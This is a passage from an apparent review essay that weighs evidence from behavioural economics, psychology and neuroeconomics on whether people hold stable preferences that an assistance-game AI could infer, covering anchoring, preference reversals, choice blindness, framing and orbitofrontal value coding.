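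Allais's other famous example is the common-ratio effect, in which someone who prefers a certain prize to a larger one that is likely but not certain may switch to the larger prize when the experimenter divides both chances of winning by the same number. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, re-examined 14,909 observations from 143 designs and found that this effect, too, depends systematically on how researchers set up the experiment.

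Independence may not be the axiom that people violate most seriously. The theories that economists built in response to Allais drop it but keep completeness, transitivity and the principle that people prefer unambiguously better gambles. In *Ever since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested all these axioms together, one participant at a time. For the vast majority, violations of independence were small relative to violations of the axioms that the newer theories keep. If that holds generally, giving the machine a theory of risk that drops independence will explain only a small part of the inconsistency in people's choices.

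### Decoys and pairs that people cannot rank

Every test so far offered people two options or a single budget line. The marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982 that adding a useless option can change which of two others people prefer. Suppose one restaurant has better food and another is closer. A third is as far away as the first, but its food is slightly worse than the first's. Hardly anyone should pick the third, since the first beats it, but adding it can make people choose the first more often.

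In a decoy effect, adding a new option makes an existing one more popular, which cannot happen under the Boltzmann formula or a random-utility model. The effect therefore shows either that an option's value depends on the other options available, or that people compare options instead of assigning each one a value.

Later researchers have often failed to reproduce the decoy effect. It appears fairly often when people compare options described by two numbers, such as a quality rating and a distance, but much less often when they see pictures or try the products. Its discoverers replied that the effect requires people to notice that one option beats the decoy and to have no strong preference beforehand. If so, decoys mostly influence choices people care little about, and would be weaker evidence against a stable θ.

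Most of these experiments also force people to choose between options, which assumes completeness. Regenwetter and colleagues object to forced choice in Tversky's design because it can make people's preferences look circular when they are indifferent or have no preference. A companion experiment let people say they were indifferent, and transitive rankings with ties still fitted their answers.

Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) used small improvements, like the extra ten pounds in the emigration example, to tell incomplete preferences from indifference. They let people choose a gamble with known odds, choose one with unknown odds, or leave the choice to chance. Many participants kept leaving it to chance across a range of improvements to one gamble, as people with incomplete preferences would. They may also have liked the random draw itself, for instance as a hedge against the unknown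 odds.

Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let participants say directly that they couldn't rank two gambles. A substantial minority did so at least once, though not often, and forcing people to choose made their answers less consistent. Some apparent errors in forced choices may therefore occur because people can't rank the gambles. If so, a machine that treats those choices as noisy readings of θ is trying to estimate a value that doesn't exist.

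### Stability over time

A person can make consistent choices during an hour in a laboratory but want something else months later. Researchers usually study stability over time by measuring a group of people twice and correlating the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means everyone keeps the same relative position, and a correlation of 0 means the first score does not help predict the second.

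How consistent people's attitudes to risk appear depends heavily on how they are measured. Renato Frey and colleagues (2017) gave a large group of adults dozens of measures, including questionnaires, reports of risky habits such as smoking, and games with real payments, and retested some of them six months later. People's stated willingness to take risks was fairly stable and was related to their habits. Their behaviour in the games was much less stable and only weakly related to what they said. Later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have found a similar gap between self-reports and games. Patience is typically measured by asking people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, and these measures often show moderate stability over weeks or months.

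A low correlation between sessions can reflect noise rather than a change in people's tastes. If half of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people and half from day-to-day noise, the correlation will be about 0.5 even if nobody's attitude to risk has changed. Averaging scores over four sessions would then raise it to about 0.8. If tastes do drift, averaging helps less, and the correlation falls as the gap between sessions grows. Even a high correlation doesn't prove that tastes are stable, because it would stay high if everybody became more cautious by the same amount.

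The weak agreement between methods is harder to dismiss. Noise in the games explains part of it, but if people had a single attitude to risk, their questionnaire answers and their wagers should still agree once researchers average over enough of each. People may instead have several attitudes to risk, each fairly stable in its own setting, so someone who rides a motorcycle might buy only government bonds. If so, a machine can learn little about a person's attitude in one setting from evidence in another.

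### From gambles to larger values

People's choices are far more orderly than chance. Twenty-five budget choices from an ordinary Dutch adult usually come close to fitting some utility function, and circular preferences are hard to find even with gambles designed to produce them. A simple function can predict well how someone will divide points between two accounts. But an assistance game also has to interpret people's departures from their best choice, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that noise is the wrong model for these. They argue that the departures are systematic, partly because many problems are too hard to solve exactly and people use heuristics instead. The lopsided answers to Allais's questions support this view, though his paradox is less universal than its reputation suggests.

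These experiments offer little evidence about how people choose between the things that matter most to them, such as a career and a friendship. Nearly all the participants were choosing between sums of money, which are easy to compare because they share a unit. Even the sandwiches and film rentals in the transitivity experiment had equal dollar values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that inferring rewards suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another, and the experiments support using the method for tasks like that.

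The evidence is mixed on whether higher stakes make people more consistent. They might, because they make people think harder, and some laboratory errors surely come from boredom. The more consistent Dutch households were also wealthier, which at least suggests that the same abilities matter in real decisions. But in the Allais experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues reviewed, people chose A and D together more often when the prizes were larger, whether the payments were real or imaginary.

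Researchers can't settle the question by running the same tests on major life decisions. Tversky could show a student the same pair of gambles 20 times because little depended on any one answer. A person decides whether to have children or leave her country only a few times, and each decision changes her circumstances before the next. With so few comparable choices, some utility function will fit whatever she does, which is the triviality problem again.

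## Do people discover their preferences or construct them when asked?

Most of the consistency experiments asked a person all her questions in one format. Someone with a stable reward function should also answer consistently when the format changes. If she prefers one bet to another, she should also put a higher price on it, and rewording the question shouldn't change her choice. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have collected many cases where people's answers do depend on how the question is asked. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who found some of the earliest cases, argued that people often have no stored answer and put one together when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference.

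CIRL assumes that a person's preferences exist before she is asked about them, since she observes θ before play begins. If she instead constructs them when asked, the machine's question may help create the preference that the machine then treats as evidence of θ.

### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 experiments used pairs of bets like this one:

- the safe bet: a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1;
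- the long shot: a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Many people who had chosen the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

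Suppose one of them would sell the safe bet for $3.50 and the long shot for $5. If those really are her lowest prices, each bet is worth exactly its price to her, so

u(long shot) = u($5) > u($3.50) = u(safe bet)

But she chose the safe bet, which requires u(safe bet) > u(long shot). Random slips don't explain this well, because they would also lead people to choose the long shot and price the safe bet higher, and few people did that.

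In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott openly set out to discredit these findings as a challenge to economics. They listed 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion, and participants' suspicion of experiments run by psychologists. They designed experiments to rule out as many of these as they could, but the reversals remained. Participants who received a flat fee put a higher price on the long shot in 56 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. Among those who played for real money, the figure was 70 per cent. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, occurred in only 13 per cent of that group's long-shot choices.

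Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a likely cause in 1990. They added choices between each bet and a sum of money to check whether people's choices were circular or their prices didn't match their choices. Only about a tenth of the reversals involved circular choices. In about two thirds, people had priced the long shot higher than their own choices implied. Because a price is a sum of money, naming one seems to draw attention to the sums in the bet, so the $16 prize raises the price.

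This fits the finding that circular choices are rare, but it creates a problem for a machine that learns from several kinds of evidence. Jeon and colleagues treat comparisons, demonstrations and corrections as evidence about one reward function, so a machine can pool them. If prices and choices disagree systematically, pooling them produces a compromise that depends on how many of each the machine collected.

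### Coherent arbitrariness

The best-known experiments on constructed prices are in Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). In one, the researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. A random device decided which of the two answers could lead to a real sale, so both answers mattered.

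A number like this, which people consider before giving their own figure, is called an anchor. The anchors carried no information about the products, yet students with numbers above the median offered 57 to 107 per cent more than the others. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average and the fifth with the lowest offered $16, though each fifth had only 11 people. The correlation between anchor and offer ranged from about 0.32 to 0.52 across the six products. Even so, more than 95 per cent of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and a better wine above an ordinary one.

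The students may not have known what the products were like or what they could resell them for, so the next experiments used an unpleasant noise, which participants could sample first and could not resell. In one, 132 people heard 30 seconds of a high-pitched tone. Some then considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, they all stated the least they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. People who had first considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, in about the same proportions, and the gap between their prices did not narrow over the nine rounds.

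An auction didn't help either. Fifty-three students first answered a question about either 10 cents or a dollar, then bid in groups of six to eight for the chance to be paid for listening. Their average bids were as follows.

| Amount in the first question | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $0.24 | $0.38 | $0.67 |
| $1 | $0.47 | $1.32 | $2.11 |

Within each row, the prices rise sensibly with the length of the noise, and a simple function could fit them. A reader has to compare the rows to see that the price level depends on the first question.

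Ariely and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people have a range of acceptable prices but no exact value within it. A woman might pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. Her number ends in 25, so she is first asked whether she would buy the ordinary bottle for $25. Her range doesn't settle the answer, but if she says yes, she has to offer more than $25 for the rare bottle to stay consistent. Each later answer has to fit the ones she remembers, so her answers become orderly whether or not the first one reflected an exact value. A person who remembered all her choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it, so a high score on the consistency tests doesn't show that her preferences existed before the test.

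This kind of order depends on people noticing the comparison. Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found that people would pay about as much to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean up all of them, when different people answered the two questions. Economists usually address this by asking the same person about both amounts, which makes the answers far more sensible. Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff found that even for everyday goods like toilet paper and tuna, the difference in price between a small and a large quantity was 2.5 times as big when one person priced both. Comparison can also reverse a ranking. In a study that Ariely and colleagues describe, people who judged two political candidates separately favoured one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district over one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who saw the two side by side favoured the candidate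 who would bring 5,000 jobs.

These results bear directly on θ, which in the office example was the rate at which the person would trade paperclips for staples. The anchors changed the rate of exchange between noise and money, but not the obvious orderings, such as better wine over worse and a short noise over a long one. The last experiment found the same effect without money, by having people choose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Those who had first considered a minute of noise would tolerate an average of 82 seconds to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would tolerate 162.

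### Replications of the anchoring results

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One swallow doesn't make a summer*, repeated the experiment with the 10-cent and 50-cent anchors. People in the high-anchor group asked for about 29 per cent more, roughly half the original effect, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). They treated this as a reason for caution about the first result. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, object that the replication was too noisy to count as a failure. Its margin of error included both no effect and a fairly large one. Nearly half the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to pull them down, and rounding to the nearest five cents would hide small differences.

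In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) ran a cleaner, preregistered test with 316 people in Amsterdam. Participants rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then stated the lowest price they would accept. Each extra euro on the dice raised that lowest price by an estimated 2 cents (95 per cent confidence interval −10 to +14 cents). Participants with the top fifth of anchors asked for only 7 per cent more than those with the bottom fifth, whereas the corresponding groups in the 2003 experiment differed by a factor of two or three. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that anchors may work better on unfamiliar goods, or when people suspect that the number is informative.

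In 2021, Lunzheng Li, Zacharias Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides published a meta-analysis of 53 studies of anchoring on prices. They found a moderate average effect, smaller than in the early experiments. Anchors have a much more dependable effect on estimates of facts, such as the height of a mountain, where people know that a right answer exists but are unsure of it. One reason to give independent replications extra weight is that in 2021 a journal retracted a different paper co-written by Ariely because it contained fabricated data. He denies fabricating the data, and the retraction didn't concern the anchoring experiments.

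So an arbitrary number can shift what people will pay or accept. But the threefold gap for the keyboard is not typical, and there may be no gap when the product is familiar and people know the number is random.

### Treats, chores and swapped photographs

Anchoring concerns how much people value something. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, asked whether people even know if an experience is good or bad. The idea came from Mark Twain's novel, in which Tom persuades his friends that whitewashing a fence is a privilege. Ariely told 146 students that he would be giving a poetry reading. He asked half of them whether they would pay $2 to attend and the other half whether they would attend if he paid them $2. Then everyone learned that the reading was free. Of the students who had been asked to pay, 35 per cent wanted to come, compared with 8 per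 cent of those who had been offered money.

The students might have taken the question as a hint about the quality of the reading. In another version, they first heard a minute of the reading and saw both questions on the same page. They answered one or the other depending on whether their social security number ended in an odd or an even digit. The gap grew to 49 per cent against 9. The digit also set the price in the question, but its size made no difference. This is compatible with the null result from Amsterdam, because the gap came from whether people first thought of the reading as something to buy or as a job.

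Other experiments test whether people recognise their own choices. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13 per cent of these rounds, or in about a quarter if we include people who later said they had suspected something. The others usually gave reasons, and some mentioned features that only the face in their hand had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. In a later study, people who had accepted a swapped photograph were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again.

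Hall and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2012 with moral and political statements, which matter more than a choice between two strangers' faces and so may be easier to remember. A trick questionnaire reversed the meaning of some statements after people had rated them. Of the 160 participants, 69 per cent accepted at least one of two reversed statements as their own view, and many argued for it. This is a problem for trying to find people's real values by asking for their reasons.

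Wording alone can also change a choice. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 example, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 people, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the participants who read this version, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Other participants read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option.

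Richard Klein and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2014 with 36 groups totaling more than 6,000 people. They found an effect of 0.60 on a standard scale, about half the original 1.13 but still substantial. Some researchers doubt that the two descriptions are equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" may suggest at least 200. David Mandel found that the effect vanished when he wrote "exactly 200", but other researchers who removed the ambiguity still found it.

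### The case for discovered preferences

Plott, whose experiments had failed to remove preference reversals, proposed in 1996 that people discover their preferences through practice. He argued that people act on impulse when a decision is unfamiliar, but that their choices come to reflect their preferences if they make similar decisions repeatedly, see the results and have something at stake. If he is right, laboratory anomalies mostly show how beginners behave. The learner in the assistive bandit model discovers her preferences this way, by trying desk layouts until she finds out which suits her.

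Experience makes choices steadier. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) gave 84 students different kinds of practice with noises that varied in loudness, length and payment. One group read descriptions of the noises, and another also heard them. A third chose between pairs in which one option was obviously better, and a fourth had to make real trade-offs. All the students then compared ten new noises in every possible pairing, and preferences settled fastest among those who had practised on trade-offs. Hoeffler and Ariely take the middle view that people construct preferences in a new domain and rely on established ones later. Consistent with this view, Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2024) found in *It's education, not gender* that anchors had a larger effect on the wage demands of people with less education and less labour-market experience.

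But steadier choices would also result if people made up an answer once and stuck to it. To tell discovery from construction, we need groups who start from different places. Experience should bring their answers together if they are discovering tastes they already had, but not if they are building on their first answers. In the noise experiments the groups stayed apart, even though people heard the noise, repeated the decision and received real money. When people heard three different noises, with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order, the first anchor still influenced their answers to the third noise more than the latest anchor did. The evidence is limited, since nine rounds in 25 minutes is little practice compared with years of buying groceries.

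Preference reversals often become less common when people trade bets repeatedly and see the prices. This could mean that markets help people discover their preferences, but Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden argued in 2003 that people may simply be moving towards the market price. In the noise auction, bids within each group converged on that group's arbitrary level. The Amsterdam participants also traded their bottles, and afterwards the members of each trading group put more similar values on the wine. Nobody had tasted any in the meantime, so they can't have been learning how much they enjoyed it.

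In "Will I Like a 'Medium' Pillow?" (2008), the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson, who had spent years demonstrating context effects, defended a different kind of stable preference. A shopper who has never used a medium pillow has to guess whether she will like it, and her guess may depend on which other pillows are on the shelf. But her body and the way she sleeps may largely determine whether she will actually like it. Simonson calls such dispositions inherent preferences and argues that experiments overlook them by focusing on small choices at the moment of purchase. He and Aner Sela later found that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in their liking for chocolate, jazz and science fiction films, and also in how often they picked the middle option from a set. Some susceptibility to context may therefore itself be a lasting trait.

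Simonson's proposal keeps a stable θ but gives up the assumption that the person observes it. It also works best for things like pillows, where she can try the options and find out which she prefers. It's harder to say what would count as finding out that she should have emigrated, since the years abroad would change the person who judges them.

### Past choices and written instructions

Even if people construct their answers when asked, one way of asking might give a machine more useful information than another. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared two ways of telling an AI agent what someone wants. In the study, 267 Americans chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. One agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, saw a person's 13 choices, and another saw only the written instructions. Each then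 predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs.

| Information about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| 13 past choices | 74% |
| 13 past choices, fitted with a standard expected-utility model | 75% |

The model in the last row assumes Boltzmann-rational errors and a utility function for money whose curvature depends on the person's attitude to risk. It did as well as the language model, so a compact function of the kind that assistance games use can capture something about individuals. But the gain is modest, since the agent with no information about the person was already right 65 per cent of the time, partly because some pairs had an obviously better option. On the harder pairs, the agent given the person's past choices was right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. A perfect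 score is probably out of reach, because people often answer such questions differently when they see them again.

Most of the useful information came from very few choices, and two from the harder pairs were enough to match the written instructions. The instructions fell short mainly because people left out what would have helped. When Claude wrote a description from the same 13 choices, an agent that saw only that description was right 73 per cent of the time. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56 per cent chose it, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

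Past choices helped most with people who showed Allais-type inconsistencies. Each additional inconsistency lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the agent given instructions and by 2.6 for the agent given past choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

These figures show that earlier choices help to predict later ones, but not that a preference existed before the first choice. The session took 27 minutes on average, and someone who made up a rule in the first few rounds and kept to it would be just as predictable. The comparison also treats the new choices as people's true preferences. If a woman writes "avoid big risks" and then takes one, the experiment counts her instruction as wrong, although she might say the choice was the mistake. When an agent had both kinds of information and they pointed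 to different choices, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time.

### What people construct their answers from

The experiments suggest that people construct their answers from likes and dislikes that are more stable than the amounts of money they name. Even in the poetry experiment, both groups on average wanted money to attend, $1.13 in one and $4.46 in the other. The first question changed how unattractive students found the reading, and it changed some students' minds, but it didn't make most of them willing to pay to attend. In a noise experiment with larger payments, people with high anchors asked for much more money, but they ranked the noise about the same as everyone else did among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk.

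So a person can have stable concerns without having a stable limit on what they will pay. Suppose a woman wants a quiet holiday cottage that her father can enter in his wheelchair. Those two concerns rule out most cottages however an agent words the question. But the most she would pay might be £500 or £700, depending on the price in the first advertisement she saw. If a suitable cottage costs £600, her concerns may not determine whether she should take it, and she may have no true limit for a machine to infer.

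Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that people construct preferences from their reasons and values is consistent with this, but choice blindness is a reason not to take every stated reason at face value. A concern is more credible if it appears in her choices, her refusals and her answers to differently worded questions on different days. A machine could use that test to separate her lasting concerns from the effects of a particular question. It might find only a range for the rates at which she would trade those concerns off, and further questions could narrow that range by prompting her to make up her mind.

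## Does the brain compute a single scale of value?

A woman's answers about what she would pay for a holiday cottage can't show whether her brain contains a rate at which she trades quiet for money. On the realist reading, θ is a cause inside her head, so neuroscientists could in principle find it. Since about 2000, researchers in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, have looked for a "common currency", a single scale on which the brain places food, money, effort and company so that it can compare them.

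### Learning signals and values

Neuroscientists use "reward" and "value" for several quantities, and not all of them could be θ. In reinforcement learning, a learner keeps an estimate V of the total reward she can expect from each situation. She corrects it after every step by the prediction error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward she has just received, s is the situation she was in, and s′ is the one she is in now. Suppose a woman expects nothing from a new café and gets a coffee worth 1 to her. If we ignore what happens afterwards, the error is 1. After enough visits she expects the coffee and the error is 0, although she enjoys it as much as before. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found this pattern in monkeys' dopamine neurons, which respond strongly to unexpected juice but hardly at all to juice that a signal has announced. The prediction error drives learning.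 A machine that mistook it for θ would conclude that she stops caring about coffee once the café becomes reliable.

The value of an option is a forecast of how good it will be, which the brain would need before the choice. Prediction error is the difference between that forecast and the outcome. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, note that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, often follows expected value when a cue appears and prediction error when the outcome arrives.

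What a person cares about is distinct from the value her brain assigns to her options. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) defines value by its role in selecting between options. By that definition, the brain of the smoker who wants to quit may still assign a high value to a cigarette as she lights it, so measuring that value wouldn't establish what her θ rewards.

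### Monkeys choosing between juices

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published the experiment that did most to persuade neuroscientists that the brain has a common currency for value. They recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. Varying the amounts let them measure the value of both juices in the same unit. If a monkey is as likely to take one drop of grape juice as three drops of apple juice, one drop of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey.

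Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three groups of neurons from this experiment. In the first group, firing varied with the value of one particular juice on offer. In the second, it depended on which juice the monkey chose. In the third, it varied with the value of the chosen juice, so in the example these neurons would fire equally for one drop of grape and three drops of apple. Firing did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to look to get it. These three variables explained the neurons' activity better than many alternatives, including the total value of the two offers and the difference between them.

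Later experiments extended the result beyond juice. Orbitofrontal neurons also reflected how long a monkey had to wait, how hard it had to work and how likely it was to be rewarded. Male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and the neurons' activity followed that trade-off. In people, brain scans found related signals when participants weighed money against food, delays or risk, and when they weighed the number of lives at stake in an imaginary rescue against its chance of success. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai acknowledge that the human signals often appear closer to the midline of the brain than the monkey ones, for reasons nobody has established.

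A common currency would also explain why circular preferences are rare. Choices based on value can be circular (A over B, B over C and C over A) only if the value of at least one option depends on the alternative. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, reported that the neurons' value signal for a juice stayed the same when the alternative changed. Choices that follow such a signal have to be transitive. Consistent with this, Nathalie Camille and colleagues found that patients with damage to the region made circular choices between foods significantly more often than healthy people.

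Researchers have also tested whether the region helps make choices. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, weak electrical stimulation disrupted monkeys' comparison of two offers without altering the value of either. The value signal also appears in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* (Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo, 2026) found that two macaques' choices satisfied this axiom, which puts options on a scale. Amygdala neurons responded equally to chances and amounts of reward that the monkey found equally good.

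### Why a correlation with value may mislead

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that these neurons' activity correlates with value but doubt that they encode it. The value they question is a number for the worth of a single outcome, r in the formula above, which is also the quantity closest to a reward function. They point out that a better juice attracts more attention, prompts quicker movements and causes more surprise if it fails to arrive. The activity of neurons that respond to any of these will therefore correlate with value.

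Neurons that only identify the options can also look like value neurons. Suppose each of a monkey's neurons responds at an arbitrary rate to each of three drinks. The three rates can fall in six orders. One matches the monkey's ranking of the drinks and one reverses it, so about a third of the neurons would seem to track value, positively or negatively. Hayden and Niv think something like this could explain why some orbitofrontal neurons become more active as value rises, some become less active, and most do neither.

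This mixture is weak evidence against value coding. Pessiglione and Daunizeau simulated a network that computes an object's value from its attributes. In the versions that reproduced the weak positive correlation found in human brain recordings, between 50 and 66 per cent of the units rose with value, and the rest fell. The figure in an earlier set of monkey recordings was 54 per cent. Arbitrary firing rates also fit the juice experiments badly, because when Padoa-Schioppa and Assad varied the amount of each juice, the neurons' firing changed in proportion.

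A more serious objection is that researchers can measure value only through choices, so anything that influences choice will correlate with the values they calculate. For example, training people to pay attention to an item can make them choose it more often, though its worth to them has presumably not changed. To separate neurons that encode value from neurons that encode preference, researchers would need a case where the two diverge and an independent measure of value. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* proposes using the neurons themselves as that measure. If their activity matches values estimated from choices in ordinary conditions, researchers can use it to infer values when choices seem biased. But this assumes that the neurons encode value in ordinary conditions, which Hayden and Niv dispute.

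Hayden and Niv suggest testing whether the signal behaves like a quantity. If it does, a monkey's neurons should respond to two new offers of 0.05 ml of juice, seen together, as they do to a single offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of no experiment that had tried this. In a later study, *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, people valued bundles of snacks and household goods at less than the sum of the items' separate values. The result of the juice test would therefore be hard to interpret, because a neural signal that accurately followed such values would fail a simple test of addition.

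### Switching the region off

If the orbitofrontal cortex computes the values behind choices, silencing it should disrupt those choices. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, trained rats on a version of the juice task with flavoured food pellets. While the rats decided, the researchers used light to switch off genetically modified neurons in the medial part of the region, near the midline. The rats chose as they normally did. The silencing did work, because it reduced how long the same rats persisted when each reward required more effort than the last. The same group had already found no effect from silencing the lateral part, farther from the midline.

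One reviewer of Gardner and colleagues' paper suggested that rats may not need the orbitofrontal cortex for choices they have practised until they are nearly automatic. *Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference* (Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two kinds of new choice. When rats chose between a familiar pair of pellets in new amounts, such as three of one against six of the other, they chose as consistently as before, whether or not the region was silenced. So they hadn't just memorised a response to each display. When both pellets were familiar but the rats had never chosen between them, their choices were inconsistent at first, and silencing the lateral part of the region made them more inconsistent.

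The unsteady choices of the untreated rats suggest that they needed to work out how a new pair of pellets compared, much as people seem to work out an unfamiliar price. A rat that stored a value for each pellet on one scale could have compared any two immediately. The region may help to build or revise a preference and matter less once the preference exists. This fits earlier work by the group, in which silencing the region did disrupt rats' choices after they had eaten one of the foods and its value to them had changed.

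By contrast, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, which Padoa-Schioppa co-wrote, found that silencing the lateral orbital area in mice made choices between juices much more variable and made the relative value of the juices shift erratically. The experiments differ in species, rewards and training, and nobody has yet shown which difference matters.

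### Choosing without a common scale

Hayden and Niv also argue that the brain doesn't need a common currency to choose. Someone looking for a flat can pick the cheapest, or compare the flats on rent, size and location in turn and take the one that wins most often. In laboratory studies, people tend to look up one attribute for all the options before moving on to the next attribute, rather than adding up everything about one option first.

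A learner can even maximise reward without learning what each action is worth. In actor-critic algorithms, a component called the critic estimates how good the present situation is overall. Another, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than that estimate. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always takes the third action, which is one of the best, but the weights don't show that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first. Shard theory, an account of human values that builds on reinforcement learning, also emphasises learned tendencies to act over calculations of value.

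Sripada replies that these algorithms use a common currency when they learn, even if they don't when they choose. The actor's weights change in response to total reward, and the learner can add up food, safety and company only if they are already on one scale. Hayden and Niv partly concede this, but they note that the rewards need not be consistent across settings. If Sripada is right about how people learn, something like a reward function may have shaped a habit that it no longer guides, as with the commuter who copied his route years ago.

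Recent evidence suggests that even the orbitofrontal cortex may compare attributes rather than whole options. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, offered two monkeys pairs of drinks, with one coloured bar showing each drink's sweetness and another showing the chance of receiving it. Of 322 neurons, only about 10 per cent at any moment reflected both attributes of the chosen drink together, while 20 to 30 per cent reflected just one. When a monkey looked at one drink's sweetness, neurons responded more strongly the sweeter it was and less strongly the sweeter the other drink was. Hayden (2025), in *Compare first, evaluate later*, sees this as challenging the standard theory that the brain first gives each option an overall value. The result comes from one region in two animals, though, and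 the separate bars may have encouraged the monkeys to compare sweetness with sweetness and chance with chance.

Walasek and Brown (2023) argue in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that people can compare options only with respect to some "covering value", such as quality as a teacher, and that no universal scale encompasses all covering values. In their example, a university is hiring a lecturer. One candidate has a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has 40 and 7. If citations measure only research value and ratings only teaching value, nothing determines whether a 22-point lead in citations outweighs a 3-point lead in teaching. The selectors have to decide which value to use, and their decision may depend on their goals or the situation.

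If covering values change with context, a person's choices can reverse even though her ranking under each value stays fixed. With three values and three candidates, preferring whichever of two candidates ranks higher on most of the values can produce the same circle as the adviser's choice of meeting places. Walasek and Brown admit they can't prove that there is no universal scale, but they argue that many puzzling choices are easier to explain without one. Their case is weaker where people make the same trade-off repeatedly. If the university hires a hundred lecturers, its choices may reveal a steady rate of exchange between citations and ratings, even if no selector ever had one in mind.

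### Values relative to the range on offer

Neurons can fire only so fast, yet people choose between ice creams one day and cars the next. The brain seems to cope by range adaptation, which stretches or shrinks the scale to fit the options available. In a simple version, the adapted value of an outcome is

(outcome − worst) / (best − worst)

where "worst" and "best" refer to the outcomes possible in the current setting. A price difference of £1 then counts for a lot among ice creams and almost nothing among cars.

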